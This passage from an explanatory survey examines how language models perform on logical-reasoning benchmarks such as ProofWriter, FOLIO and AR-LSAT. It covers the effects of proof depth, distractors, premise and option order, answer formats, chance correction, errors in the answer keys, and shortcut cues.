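Depth still matters a little when the translations are unreliable, because a deeper proof relies on more sentences and one mistranslation can break it. This may be why StarCoder+, a much smaller model, lost some accuracy on deeper questions even with the solver. Olausson and colleagues suggest it had more trouble translating as the problems got larger.

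### Hard theories of the same size

ProofWriter's rule language can encode 3SAT, the puzzles about three-part "or" statements. Because 3SAT is *NP-complete*, Richardson and Sabharwal conclude in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* that deciding whether a theory's facts and rules can all be true together is NP-complete too. Checking a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick, but every known method of finding one can become impractically slow as the problem grows.

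NP-completeness concerns the worst case, but theories drawn at random are mostly easy. Richardson and Sabharwal ran Z3 on the RuleTaker data and counted its *decisions*, where the solver guesses whether something is true, and its *conflicts*, where a guess leads to a contradiction and the solver has to back up. The median was zero for both, so a typical problem involved no guessing.

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) uses a known property of random 3SAT to find hard problems. As the number of statements per yes-or-no variable rises, random puzzles go from nearly always having a solution to almost never having one. The paper puts the switch at about 4.267 statements per variable, where a puzzle is equally likely to have a solution or not. Puzzles near this point tend to be hard because the answer is difficult to guess from superficial features.

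Richardson and Sabharwal drew puzzles from this region and turned them into RuleTaker theories. They used only five to seven variables, to keep the theories about as large as the originals. Two models trained on ordinary RuleTaker problems did little better than guessing on them. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Test | Always giving the most common answer | T5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
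| Ordinary RuleTaker problems | 43.0 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Hard problems of similar size | 50.0 | 57.7 | 59.6 |

Seven yes-or-no variables have only 128 combinations, so the problems were not difficult because of their size. Some of the drop must come from unfamiliarity with hard problems, since the models had trained on easy ones. When Richardson and Sabharwal trained T5 on a large set of hard problems in a similar language, it scored 98.0% on new ones with five variables and 88.3% on those with twelve. But on hard problems larger than any in its training, accuracy fell from 80.7% with 20 variables to 51.8% with 50, so what the model had learned worked on somewhat larger problems but was not a general method.

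### Adding distractors and shuffling the rules

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, varied the number of needed rules, the number of distractors and the order of the rules separately. They generated 200 problems for each proof size from 4 to 12 rules, added 0, 5 or 10 distracting rules, and presented the rules in several orders. Every conclusion was provable, and a model got credit only if its whole proof was valid. These are GPT-4-turbo's results in percent, first with the rules in the order the proof uses them and then with the rules shuffled:

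| Needed rules | No distractors | 5 distractors | 10 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.0 / 98.8 | 98.0 / 99.0 | 97.0 / 97.7 |
| 8 | 99.0 / 93.5 | 89.5 / 82.2 | 81.5 / 70.5 |
| 12 | 96.5 / 80.8 | 80.5 / 57.2 | 57.5 / 40.0 |

The total number of rules was a poor guide to difficulty. On problems with 15 shuffled rules, GPT-4-turbo proved 96.5% of the conclusions that needed 5 of the rules but only 74.2% of those that needed 10. The remaining rules in each problem were distractors.

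Adding ten distractors barely affected accuracy on the 4-rule proofs but lowered it by about 40 points on the 12-rule proofs. If the risk of error at each step were constant, a model that completes four steps 97% of the time would complete twelve about 91% of the time, but GPT-4-turbo did so only 57.5% of the time. The risk of error at each step apparently rose as the proofs got longer.

Shuffling the rules doesn't change the logic, but it lowered accuracy by up to 23 points. Chen and colleagues found that models tended to use the rules in the order listed. When the next rule didn't apply yet, they sometimes invented a fact that would make it apply. On 12-rule problems without distractors, GPT-4-turbo invented facts in 1.5% of its answers when the rules were in proof order and 10% when they were in random order.

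A different order doesn't always hurt, and its effect depends on the model. GPT-4-turbo generally did better with the rules exactly reversed than in random order, while Google's PaLM 2-L generally did worst with them reversed. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), shuffling raised GPT-4o's score and lowered that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one of its examples, GPT-4o worked from top to bottom, which happened to suit the shuffled order. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reversing the premises made most models commit fewer fallacies.

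Premise order probably matters less when a model writes out its steps. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) trained models to answer without written steps. Their accuracy was nearly perfect when the premises were in a fixed order, but about 40% on five-step problems when the premises were shuffled.

### Newer reasoning models

*Reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, cope much better with distractors. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, generated problems with up to 20 distracting rules and shuffled the premises. Each distractor shares a predicate with the useful rules, so a model can't dismiss it just because it is about something else. Each figure below is the percentage of correct answers on 576 problems:

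| Model | No distractors | 10 distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4 | 91.0 | 89.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 79.0 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 62.0 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1 | 60.9 | 54.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made two errors without distractors and seven with 20, but the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 lost less than two points with high reasoning effort and more than 13 with reasoning off. Zheng and colleagues also varied depth from 5 to 20 and, separately, *width*, the number of "and" and "or" connectives in the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort stayed accurate even when both were 20.

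Evidence on depth alone is mixed. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models on plain chains of rules, and most were still nearly perfect at 128 steps. But the test was easy, because the examples printed in the paper list the rules in proof order and the correct answer to every question about a plain chain was True. A model that always answered True would have scored 100% on those questions.

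In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim found a much earlier decline, with even GPT-5.5 falling to 67% at depth 20. Their problems are harder because the rules are in random order, half of the questions are unprovable, and many rules have two or more conditions. A proof has to establish every condition, so the number of premises grows quickly with depth. At depth 22 the median problem was about 62,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words) long.

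Every premise in these problems is needed, so depth and length rise together. To separate them, Al-Negheimish and colleagues wrote 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about conclusions at several depths within each one. They tested four open-weight models:

| Proof depth | Median length of original problems, in tokens | Accuracy on original problems | Accuracy in programs of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
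| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

In programs of the same length, accuracy fell by 17 points between depths 0 and 10. At depth 0, the longer programs lowered accuracy by nearly 14 points. This is also a distractor effect, because a depth-0 question is about a stated fact, and almost everything else in the program is irrelevant to it.

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 reasoning models on puzzles in which each statement changes something about certain people, such as the color of their socks. GPT-5 scored 100% with 20 statements and 76% with 250. Some of that drop came from a cap on input and output length, which GPT-5 exceeded in 32 of its 350 longest puzzles. Most models did worst when between a quarter and a half of the statements concerned the person in the question, probably because, at a fixed length, fewer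 distractors mean more steps to follow. These statements take effect in sequence, unlike the premises of a deduction, so the results may not apply directly to ProofWriter or FOLIO.

The amount of search a problem requires has the clearest independent effect. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of if–then rules, a starting fact and a goal, and asked for the next step in the proof. They measured search by *lookahead*, the number of steps one has to explore to know which first step is right. An unbranched chain has a lookahead of 1 however long it is, because only one first step is possible. When there were several possible first steps, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 began to collapse at lookaheads between 10 and 64. With two possible first steps, it settled at around 50%, the same as guessing.

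In a related task, the models had to find a path through a network of numbered points. They did much better on unbranched chains than on networks with two branches, but still failed when the chains were very long. When Rameshkumar and colleagues listed a chain's links in path order, every model was nearly perfect, so order still affected the performance of 2025's reasoning models.

Of the four benchmarks, AR-LSAT depends most on search, but its searches are small. The committee puzzle, for example, has only 128 possible arrangements. Al-Negheimish and colleagues cite ZebraLogic, an earlier benchmark of logic puzzles on which accuracy fell sharply only above ten million possibilities.

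## How does the answer format change the score?

The same accuracy can mean different things on different benchmarks, because guessing works better when there are fewer options. Random guessing is right 50% of the time when the answers are True or False, 33.3% when Unknown is a third answer, and 20% on AR-LSAT, which has five options.

### Correcting for chance

The *chance-corrected score* puts different formats on one scale:

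(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing scores 0% and a perfect model scores 100%. These are some historical results, with the GPT-4 figures from Pan and colleagues:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on template English, ParaRules (2020) | 66.6% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4 with chain-of-thought, open-world ProofWriter (2023) | 68.1% | 33.3% | 52% |
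| GPT-4 with chain-of-thought, FOLIO (2023) | 70.6% | 33.3% | 56% |
| GPT-4 with chain-of-thought, AR-LSAT (2023) | 35.1% | 20% | 19% |

The first two accuracies are nearly equal, but the corrected scores are 19 points apart.

The formula assumes that a model solves a share *s* of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest. If the chance level is *c*, its accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, and solving for *s* gives the formula. On this assumption, GPT-4 solved about 19% of the AR-LSAT questions and guessed on the others.

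Models can often rule out some wrong options without finding the answer. A model that always ruled out three wrong options of the five in AR-LSAT, then guessed between the last two, would score 50%. The correction for guessing lowers this to 37.5%, as if the model had solved three eighths of the questions and guessed at random among all five options on the rest.

Models can also make consistent errors. The RoBERTa model in the table scored 26.6% on ParaRules questions of depth 3, or −47% after correction. Random guessing would give a corrected score of about 0%, so the model's errors were far from random.

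Unbalanced labels also let a model score above chance without reasoning. In FOLIO's test set, always answering True scores 38.5%, or about 8% after correction for guessing. The ProofWriter sample that Pan and colleagues used has equal numbers of each label, so the same strategy would score zero after correction. Where labels are unbalanced, always giving the most common label is a better baseline than uniform guessing. Olausson and colleagues used this baseline for FOLIO and found that the small model StarCoder+ did no better when it answered directly.

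Superficial cues can raise the baseline further. In ProofWriter theories without negation, checking the question for "not" rules out one of the three answers. If half the questions came from such theories, a model that used this cue and otherwise guessed would score about 42%. Using 42% as the chance level lowers GPT-4's corrected score on ProofWriter from 52% to 45%.

The correction for guessing never changes the ranking of models on a single benchmark, so it matters only for comparisons between formats. It doesn't make the benchmarks equally difficult, and it magnifies sampling error. A margin of error of 3 points in accuracy becomes 6 points on a true-or-false benchmark and 3.75 on one with five options.

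### Why Unknown is a special answer

One proof is enough to establish True or False, but Unknown requires showing that neither the conclusion nor its opposite can be proved. A program can do this for ProofWriter's small theories. No procedure can always do it for first-order logic in general, but it is often possible to show that the answer is Unknown by describing two situations that fit the premises, one in which the conclusion holds and one in which it doesn't.

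A solver-assisted method can also return Unknown because the translation into logic lost information. In an example from Olausson and colleagues, the model translated "Nazi German politician" as a single predicate, NaziGermanPolitician. The solver then could not prove that Heinrich Schmidt was German, so it returned Unknown instead of True.

In first-order logic, removing a premise never makes a new conclusion follow. Losing a fact can therefore change an answer from True or False to Unknown, but not from Unknown to True or False. Losing a condition from a rule is more dangerous, because the rule then applies to cases it shouldn't.

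This pattern shows up in GPT-4's results on FOLIO. Olausson and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of a method's True and False answers that were correct, and *recall*, the share of questions with a True or False answer that the method got right:

| | Solver-assisted | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on True and False | 93% | 81% |
| Recall on True and False | 60% | 75% |
| Share of all answers that were Unknown | 57% | 41% |
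| Overall accuracy | 72.5% | 75.3% |

The solver-assisted method was usually right when it answered True or False, but it missed many conclusions that the premises proved or disproved. The difference in overall accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

The published figures imply that about 36% of the questions had the answer Unknown. The solver-assisted method got roughly 95% of those right, and chain-of-thought got roughly 75%. The share of Unknown answers therefore affects which method scores higher. At these rates, chain-of-thought would lead by 15 points on a benchmark with no Unknown answers, and the solver-assisted method would lead if half the answers were Unknown.

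### What five options add

True, False and Unknown are the same for every question, but AR-LSAT's options are statements about the particular puzzle. A model can test them against the rules instead of working out a solution from nothing. Zhong and colleagues found that 15.6% of the test questions ask for an acceptable arrangement. In the puzzle about the student recital, one such question lists five possible orders:

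| Option | Result |
|---|---|
| Ginny, Fernando, Hakim, Kevin, Juanita | Kevin must play before Hakim |
| Ginny, Juanita, Kevin, Hakim, Fernando | Kevin must play before Juanita |
| Ginny, Kevin, Hakim, Juanita, Fernando | Hakim must play next to Fernando |
| Kevin, Ginny, Juanita, Fernando, Hakim | Breaks no rule |
| Kevin, Juanita, Fernando, Hakim, Ginny | Ginny must play before Fernando |

Without the options, a model would have to construct a legal order itself.

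Listing the options together also lets a model compare them, so it can choose one it is unsure about if the other four look worse. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, removed this comparison on general knowledge and science questions. They showed models one option at a time, asked for a score from 0 to 100, and picked the highest. Ties were common. On the general knowledge questions, the tie-breaking rule decided whether the answer was correct for 12.7% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 21.2% with Llama 3.1 8B. This method also can't handle options such as "all of the above", which make sense only alongside the others.

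Solver-assisted methods can use the fact that exactly one option is correct. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4 write 20 formalizations of each AR-LSAT question. It used a solver to test every option under each formalization and discarded those that did not make exactly one option correct. It then chose the answer by a vote among the remaining formalizations.

Discarding the faulty formalizations raised accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%, whereas increasing the number of formalizations from 10 to 20 had added less than one point. Most of the improvement therefore came from information in the answer format, which wouldn't be available for the same question without options. A wrong formalization can still pass the check by making exactly one option correct. Among questions with at least one surviving formalization, the final answer was right 85.5% of the time.

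The same check left accuracy on ProofWriter unchanged at 98.3%. There was little room for improvement, and a formalization that loses a fact still gives a single valid label, Unknown. The check also matters less for stronger models. Kimi K2.5 scored 95.7% on AR-LSAT with chain-of-thought alone and 95.4% with the full method.

### Does the order of the options matter?

Shuffling the options doesn't change which statement is correct, but it can change a model's answer. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DivLogicEval*, tested this on logic questions with four options, built from statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". They rotated the options so that each appeared in every position, and counted a question as solved only if the model got all four versions right:

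| Model | Correct in one order | Correct in all four orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32.2% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 32.4% | 8.0% |

These results are also a rough test of the chance correction. With four options, both models have a corrected score of about 10%. If they either knew the answer or guessed afresh each time, they would also get all four versions right about 10% of the time. The actual figures are close to that, but they differ between the two models, and the corrected scores don't show this difference.

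Newer reasoning models are much less sensitive to the order of the answer options. Ku shuffled the options in 1,037 LSAT questions on logical reasoning and reading comprehension, none of them logic games. Shuffling didn't significantly change accuracy for any of the eight models. GPT-5 got three questions right only in the original order and two right only in the shuffled order.

A model's average score can stay nearly the same when the answer options are shuffled, even if many of its individual answers change. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 56.7% before shuffling and 57.5% after, but 150 questions went from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right, about 30% of the test. The new order may not have caused these changes. When Ku asked the same model each question five times without shuffling, all five answers agreed for only 35% of the questions. A test of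 option order should therefore also repeat the original order to measure how much the answers vary without shuffling.

Hanna and Feng reduced this randomness by setting the models' *temperature*, which controls how much their output varies, to zero. Llama 3.1 8B still changed its answer to 54.7% of general knowledge questions when the options were rotated. Asking it to reason first raised its accuracy by 6.5 points and made that accuracy nearly the same wherever the correct option was placed, but the model still changed its answer to 53.3% of questions.

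### What happens without the options?

Models can gain much more from answer options than lucky guesses, which are all the chance correction accounts for. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave 27 models the same questions with and without options. The questions came from 15 benchmarks on subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, but not from any of the four compared here. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning.

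Guessing can't explain gains of this size. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without options. Guessing among four options whenever it didn't know the answer would have raised its score to about 83%, yet nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options. Choosing the option closest to a wrong answer explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

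Some of the gap may come from grading, since a program had to recognize which free-form answers were correct. Hanna and Feng avoided part of this problem by having a model answer without seeing the options, then using a language model to match that answer to one of them. With this method, accuracy on general knowledge questions fell by 0.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 5.8 points for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Answer options can lower a model's score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed them from a test about what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs, and reasoning models scored higher. With options, these models often abandoned step-by-step deduction and looked for ways to justify one of the choices. Qwen3-8B with reasoning off did worse when the options were removed, dropping from 55.7% to 51.0%.

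The same experiment would be hard to run on AR-LSAT. Without the answer choices, a question such as "Which one of the following could be true?" has many correct answers, and Raman and colleagues excluded questions of this kind. A benchmark could instead ask for every arrangement that the rules allow, which a program could grade exactly, but that is a harder task than the original.

### Turning everything into multiple choice

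Pan and colleagues converted all five of their benchmarks, including ProofWriter, FOLIO and AR-LSAT, to multiple choice. Each problem has a context, a question and lettered options, and the model answers with a letter. All the benchmarks are therefore scored the same way, so differences in scores between them don't come from one accepting free-form answers and another requiring a label.

The number of options varies even within a benchmark. LogicalDeduction, a set of puzzles about putting objects in order, has three, five or seven options depending on the question. If each number were equally common, random guessing would score about 22.5%.

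The options also differ in content. AR-LSAT's options give a model statements to check against the rules, while ProofWriter's True, False and Unknown don't, even with letters added.

Converting in the other direction, by turning each AR-LSAT option into a separate yes-or-no question, would make the tasks more alike. One question might ask whether C and E could both be on committee Y, and a model could no longer compare the options. But for a puzzle that asks which option could be true, four of the five answers would be No, so a model that always answered No would score 80%, or 60% after a correction that assumes a chance level of 50%.

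## How often is the answer key wrong?

About one FOLIO label in twelve is wrong, and errors are much more common in the logical formulas that accompany the sentences. In AR-LSAT, the answer key is wrong for roughly one test question in thirty. ProofWriter appears to have very few errors. Kazemi and colleagues found faulty rewordings in ParaRules but did not report how many.

FOLIO's labels and formulas affect different scores. Researchers grade answers against the labels, so a wrong label penalizes correct reasoning, whether the model works in words or uses a solver. The formulas matter when researchers compare a model's translation with the annotators' version. They don't directly affect a solver-assisted method's answers, because the solver works from the model's own formulas.

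### Two reviewers check FOLIO by hand

The best figures for FOLIO come from *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, for which two reviewers went through the whole validation set. One was a PhD student and the other a research fellow, and both had studied logic as part of a mathematical education. Each reviewed half of the items and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether the formula was correct for 9.1% of the items, and about whether the English was ambiguous for 10.2%. They settled every disagreement by discussion. These are their final counts:

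| Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect formula | 117 of 275 items | 42.5% |
| Incorrect formula: syntactic error | 29 of 275 items | 10.5% |
| Incorrect formula: semantic error | 88 of 275 items | 32.0% |
| Ambiguous English | 49 of 275 items | 17.8% |
| Wrong label | 17 of 202 conclusions | 8.4% |

The percentage of wrong labels has a different denominator from the other figures because only conclusions have labels. The 275 items are 73 stories and 202 conclusions. The paper describes the 17 wrong labels as 8.4% of the dataset, but they are 8.4% of the conclusions and 6.2% of all 275 items.

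The 42.5% is a share of stories, not of sentences, and each story has roughly six sentences. The paper estimates that the validation set has 640 sentences. If every incorrect story had just one wrong formula, 18% of the sentences would have a wrong formula. The true share is probably higher, since at least one story has errors in several sentences.

The main finding holds even though the reviewers disagreed about whether roughly 25 items were correct. If they had wrongly counted all of those as errors, 92 incorrect items would still remain, a third of the total.

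### What the errors look like

One story in the paper's appendix is about a school club and a member called Bonnie. In its original formulas, "Student" is misspelled as "Studen" and "bonnie" as "bonne". A solver treats bonne and bonnie as two different individuals, so a fact about one doesn't carry over to the other. The reviewers classed typos like these as syntactic errors, along with unbalanced parentheses and variables not introduced by a "for all" or "there exists".

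The same story has a semantic error, in which the formula doesn't match the meaning of the English. Under one premise, all young children and teenagers in the club who want to further both their academic careers and their educational opportunities attend the school. The formula leaves out the educational opportunities, so the rule also covers those who want to further only their academic careers. The formula also joins "young children" and "teenagers" with an "or" that excludes anyone who is both.

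A sentence is ambiguous, by the reviewers' definition, if it has more than one defensible translation and the translations aren't equivalent. "Some pets are not mammals" could mean that at least one pet is not a mammal:

∃x (Pet(x) ∧ ¬Mammal(x)),

where ¬ means "not". Because "pets" is plural, it could also mean that there are at least two. FOLIO's annotators sometimes used one reading and sometimes the other, so a model has no reliable way to match the key.

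"Either … or" causes similar trouble. FOLIO's official rule is that the phrase excludes "both", but Olausson and colleagues compared the sentences with their formulas and found no consistent pattern. For example, the formula for a premise that an animal is either a rabbit or a squirrel allows it to be both, so a model that followed the official rule would produce a translation that doesn't match FOLIO's.

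Of the 49 ambiguous items, 37 (about 76%) also had an incorrect formula, compared with 35% of the other items. Unclear English may have led the annotators into mistakes. Length may also explain part of the difference, since longer stories have more chances to contain both an ambiguity and an error.

### The effect on translation scores

Correcting the formulas raised translation scores by 11 to 23 percentage points. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* tested three models on the original and corrected data, counting a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula. These are the results in percent:

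| Model | Original data | Corrected data | Corrected data, unambiguous items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5 | 58.5 | 65.0 |

The faulty key also hid most of the difference between the models. Gemma led GPT-4o-mini by 2.5 points on the original data and by 12.7 points on the corrected data. Only 57.5% of the original items had a correct formula, so even a perfect translator could hardly have scored higher, and Gemma was already close to that limit.

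The reviewers corrected both the reference formulas and the list of symbols the models were given to use, and both corrections contributed to the gain. Misspelled or inconsistent symbols had put models at a disadvantage. The reviewers didn't see the tested models' outputs while making corrections, so they can't have favored any model's style.

### Why the labels and formulas disagree

A solver can check a label by testing whether the annotators' formulas prove the conclusion, disprove it or do neither. When the reviewers ran this check with Z3 on the original formulas, the result differed from the given label for about 36 of the 202 conclusions (18%). That is about twice the number of wrong labels, so at least half of the mismatches must have another cause. The paper attributes most of these to errors in the formulas, where the label was right but Z3 gave a different answer because the translation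 was bad. A smaller group, which the paper puts at 2%, depends on background knowledge that the story doesn't state.

A label can agree with its formulas even when one of the formulas is wrong. One conclusion in the club story is that Bonnie often performs in school talent shows, and its label, Unknown, is correct. The premises use the predicate PerformOftenIn, but the original formula for the conclusion uses Perform, which appears nowhere else. Once the typing errors are fixed so that a solver can run the formulas, it will return Unknown because no premise contains Perform. It would still return Unknown, and so match the label, even if the premises proved that Bonnie performs often. This helps explain how 42.5% of the items can have a wrong formula when only 18% of the labels fail the check.

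The 18% is still surprising, because Han and colleagues had run a similar check with their own inference engine. Either some of the published formulas are not the ones that passed, or the two programs interpret some formulas differently.

### The 22 examples that LINC left out

Olausson and colleagues had already found errors in FOLIO in 2023, when they tested their solver-assisted method, LINC. They removed 22 of the 204 validation examples for three reasons:

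- In 4, a formula had unbalanced parentheses.
- In 8, the label didn't match the result of running the formulas through Prover9, which they confirmed by hand.
- In 10, the number of formulas differed from the number of premises.

A program can find all three kinds of fault, but it would miss most semantic errors. Olausson and colleagues discovered more problems when they looked at the 21 remaining questions that GPT-4 got wrong both with chain-of-thought and with the solver. They judged that 16 of these were faulty or ambiguous:

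- 5 had a wrong formula that had led to a wrong label.
- 4 depended on a named individual being an animal, which the story didn't make clear.
- 4 had a sentence fragment as a premise, such as "Either Zaha Hadid's design style or Kelly Wearstler's design style."
- 2 contained the odd premise that Ben is "either from The Simpsons or funny".
- 1 had a conclusion about Barutin, a settlement in Bulgaria, that was probably meant to be about Barutin Cove in Antarctica. Correcting it would change the label.

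Adding the 22 they had removed gives 38 problematic examples out of 204, or 19%. The true number may be higher, because they didn't examine the questions that GPT-4 got right with at least one method. If all eight mismatches in the first group were wrong labels, 14 of the 204 examples would have wrong labels, or 6.9%. This is close to the 8.4% the two reviewers found in 2026.

Both sets of errors are public, but they can't be matched by line number because Olausson and colleagues used FOLIO v0.0, while the 2026 reviewers numbered their items by the later version on Hugging Face. The wording also differs between versions. The first premise about talent shows applies to people in general in v0.0, but only to people in the club in the later version. A proper comparison would have to pair the stories by content and check whether each old error survived the revision.

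### Other attempts to clean FOLIO

A second check found fewer wrong labels, but its method could hide them. In *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026) ran the annotators' formulas through the theorem prover Vampire. Of 203 validation examples, 154 passed as published, 10 passed after automatic repair, and 39 still had problems. Ni et al. put potential label errors at 1.5% of the validation set, or about three examples.

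In their repair process, one language model looks for translation errors and another corrects the formulas, until the prover's result matches the given label. If the label is wrong, the process may end with a wrong formula that produces it. The process also left 19% of the examples unresolved. The 8.4% figure is more credible because the two human reviewers checked the labels against the English as well as the formulas.

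Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models*, give the clearest evidence of how a faulty key affects scores. They removed 74 of 534 Wikipedia-based FOLIO questions (14%) because of missing or contradictory common knowledge, ambiguity, inconsistent premises, vague wording or typos, and wrong answers in the key. GPT-4's accuracy with chain-of-thought rose from 84.46% on the full set to 95.00% on the remaining questions.

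These figures imply that GPT-4 matched the key on only 14 of the 74 removed questions, or 19%. Random guessing would match about a third. LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model, matched 22, close to chance. A strong model should do worse than guessing when the key is wrong, because it will often reach the correct answer and lose credit for it. But Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they identified the faulty questions. If they looked mainly at the ones GPT-4 had missed, the rise in accuracy overstates how much faulty questions lower scores.

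Errors in FOLIO's training set also matter, because researchers use it to train models and as a source of worked examples for prompts. Ni, Xiao and Liang checked its 1,001 examples and found that 304 still had problems after automatic repair. They estimated that 3.8% might have wrong labels. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) identified seven training examples with annotation errors. In one, a premise's formula wrongly implies that every professional with a high win ratio belongs to the "Big3". They suggest this error may have caused the example's wrong label.

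A language model could reduce the work of checking the training set by hand. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* used Gemma to judge each formula in the validation set and propose corrections, and human reviewers started with the items it flagged as doubtful. In a simulation where reviewers made no mistakes, 90% of the formulas were correct after reviewers had checked about 20% of the items. Without Gemma, reviewers working in random order would have to check 76% of the items to reach the same level.

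For each item, the corrected validation set lists the old and new formulas, the reason for each change and any ambiguity. For conclusions, it also lists the old and new labels. Ni, Xiao and Liang have released their own repaired version, so "cleaned" FOLIO can refer to either.

### ProofWriter

ProofWriter's labels come from a program, so they are correct if the program is correct. Tafjord and colleagues fixed the known faults in the generator. A bug could still affect many labels at once, so independent checks are useful.

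Solver-assisted methods can check labels indirectly, because a correct translation and deduction will disagree with a wrong label. Zheng, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 344 ProofWriter problems of depth 5 for the theorem prover Vampire, whose answers matched about 99% of the labels. They allowed up to three attempts when the answer and label disagreed, which favors agreement. But the same procedure matched only 71% of the labels on FOLIO, so retries alone can't explain the ProofWriter result.

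Their sample had no Unknown questions, the ones whose labels can conflict with first-order logic because ProofWriter applies its rules only forwards. *Draft-and-Prune*, by Ni and colleagues, reports results that cover all three labels. With GPT-4o, its own method scored 99.67% on ProofWriter, and LINC, which uses a first-order prover, scored 99.5%. For scores to be this high, wrong labels and conflicts of this kind must both be rare in the questions tested. All of this evidence concerns the open-world version.

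### ParaRules

ParaRules labels follow the logic behind the original sentences, so they can be wrong for the reworded text if the rewording changed the meaning. One bad rewording can affect many labels, because each theory has several questions and the same rewording may appear in more than one theory.

A high score on ParaRules is weaker evidence of a correct answer key than a high score on ProofWriter, because the models that scored about 99% were trained on ParaRules and may have learned its loose readings.

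### AR-LSAT

Professional exam writers produced the AR-LSAT questions, and the exam's administrators occasionally withdraw a faulty one. One logic-game question in the past exams Malik collected had been retracted. Researchers can also introduce errors when they turn exam papers into data files.

Ni and colleagues found such errors in the 230-question test set while working on *Draft-and-Prune*. They removed one mismatched question and changed the answers to eight others, or 3.5% of the remaining 229. Seven of the eight come from the December 2016 exam. The exam writers are unlikely to have made seven mistakes in one set of logic games, so the errors probably arose when someone copied or converted the answers.

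Ni and colleagues still report their main results on the original 230 questions so that readers can compare them with earlier work. These errors probably affect most published AR-LSAT scores too. They made little difference when the best systems scored 30%, but they matter for a model like Kimi K2.5, which got only about ten questions wrong.

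## Can a model score well without doing the deduction?

Even when the answer key is correct, a model can get the right answer without deducing it from the premises. A program that generates problems can leave patterns in them that reveal the answer. The conclusion may also be common knowledge, or the model may have seen the question during training.

### Deleting a premise that the proof needs

If a model relies on a proof, its answer should change when the proof breaks. Clark and colleagues tested this on the RoBERTa model they trained on questions up to depth 5. They took 5,904 questions about provable statements, deleted one premise at a time and asked each question again, which gave 113,978 altered problems. They used only theories without negation, because under negation as failure, deleting a premise can make new conclusions provable.

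Most deletions removed a distractor, and the model then correctly kept its answer more than 99% of the time. When the deleted premise was needed by every proof, the answer should have changed from True to False, but it did so only 81% of the time. In the other 19%, the model still answered True, so its original answer, though correct, had not depended on a premise that the deduction requires.

Ordinary accuracy barely showed this, since the model had scored 99.4% on the original questions. It still scored 96.3% on the altered problems, because more than four fifths of the deletions left the correct answer unchanged.

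The word-replacement test, which lowered RoBERTa's score from 99.3% to 83.3%, is harder to interpret. Each word always had the same substitute, which preserved both the logical structure and any statistical patterns. A model could have reached 83.3% by using either.

To check whether easy cues gave away the answers, Clark and colleagues also trained a much simpler model on the same data. It scored 64.1% on D5, where guessing would score 50%. Crude cues therefore help only a little, but a stronger model may find subtler ones.

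### Counting the rules instead of applying them

One such cue is the number of rules. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses generated problems much like ProofWriter's attribute theories, with facts about Alice and rules linking one adjective to another. Without negation, an extra rule can create new proofs but never undo one, so a randomly chosen statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. In one of the paper's datasets, the answer was True for about half of the problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. A model could do well on the problems with the most rules just by always answering True to them.

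To find out whether BERT, an earlier language model, had learned to reason or had learned such patterns, Zhang and colleagues generated problems in two ways. The rule-first method draws facts and rules at random, then computes what follows. The label-first method decides which statements will be true, then draws facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem of the permitted size, and the correct way to solve a problem doesn't depend on where it came from. These are the accuracies in percent:

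| Training data | Test data | Depth 2 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.7 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.3 | 57.3 |
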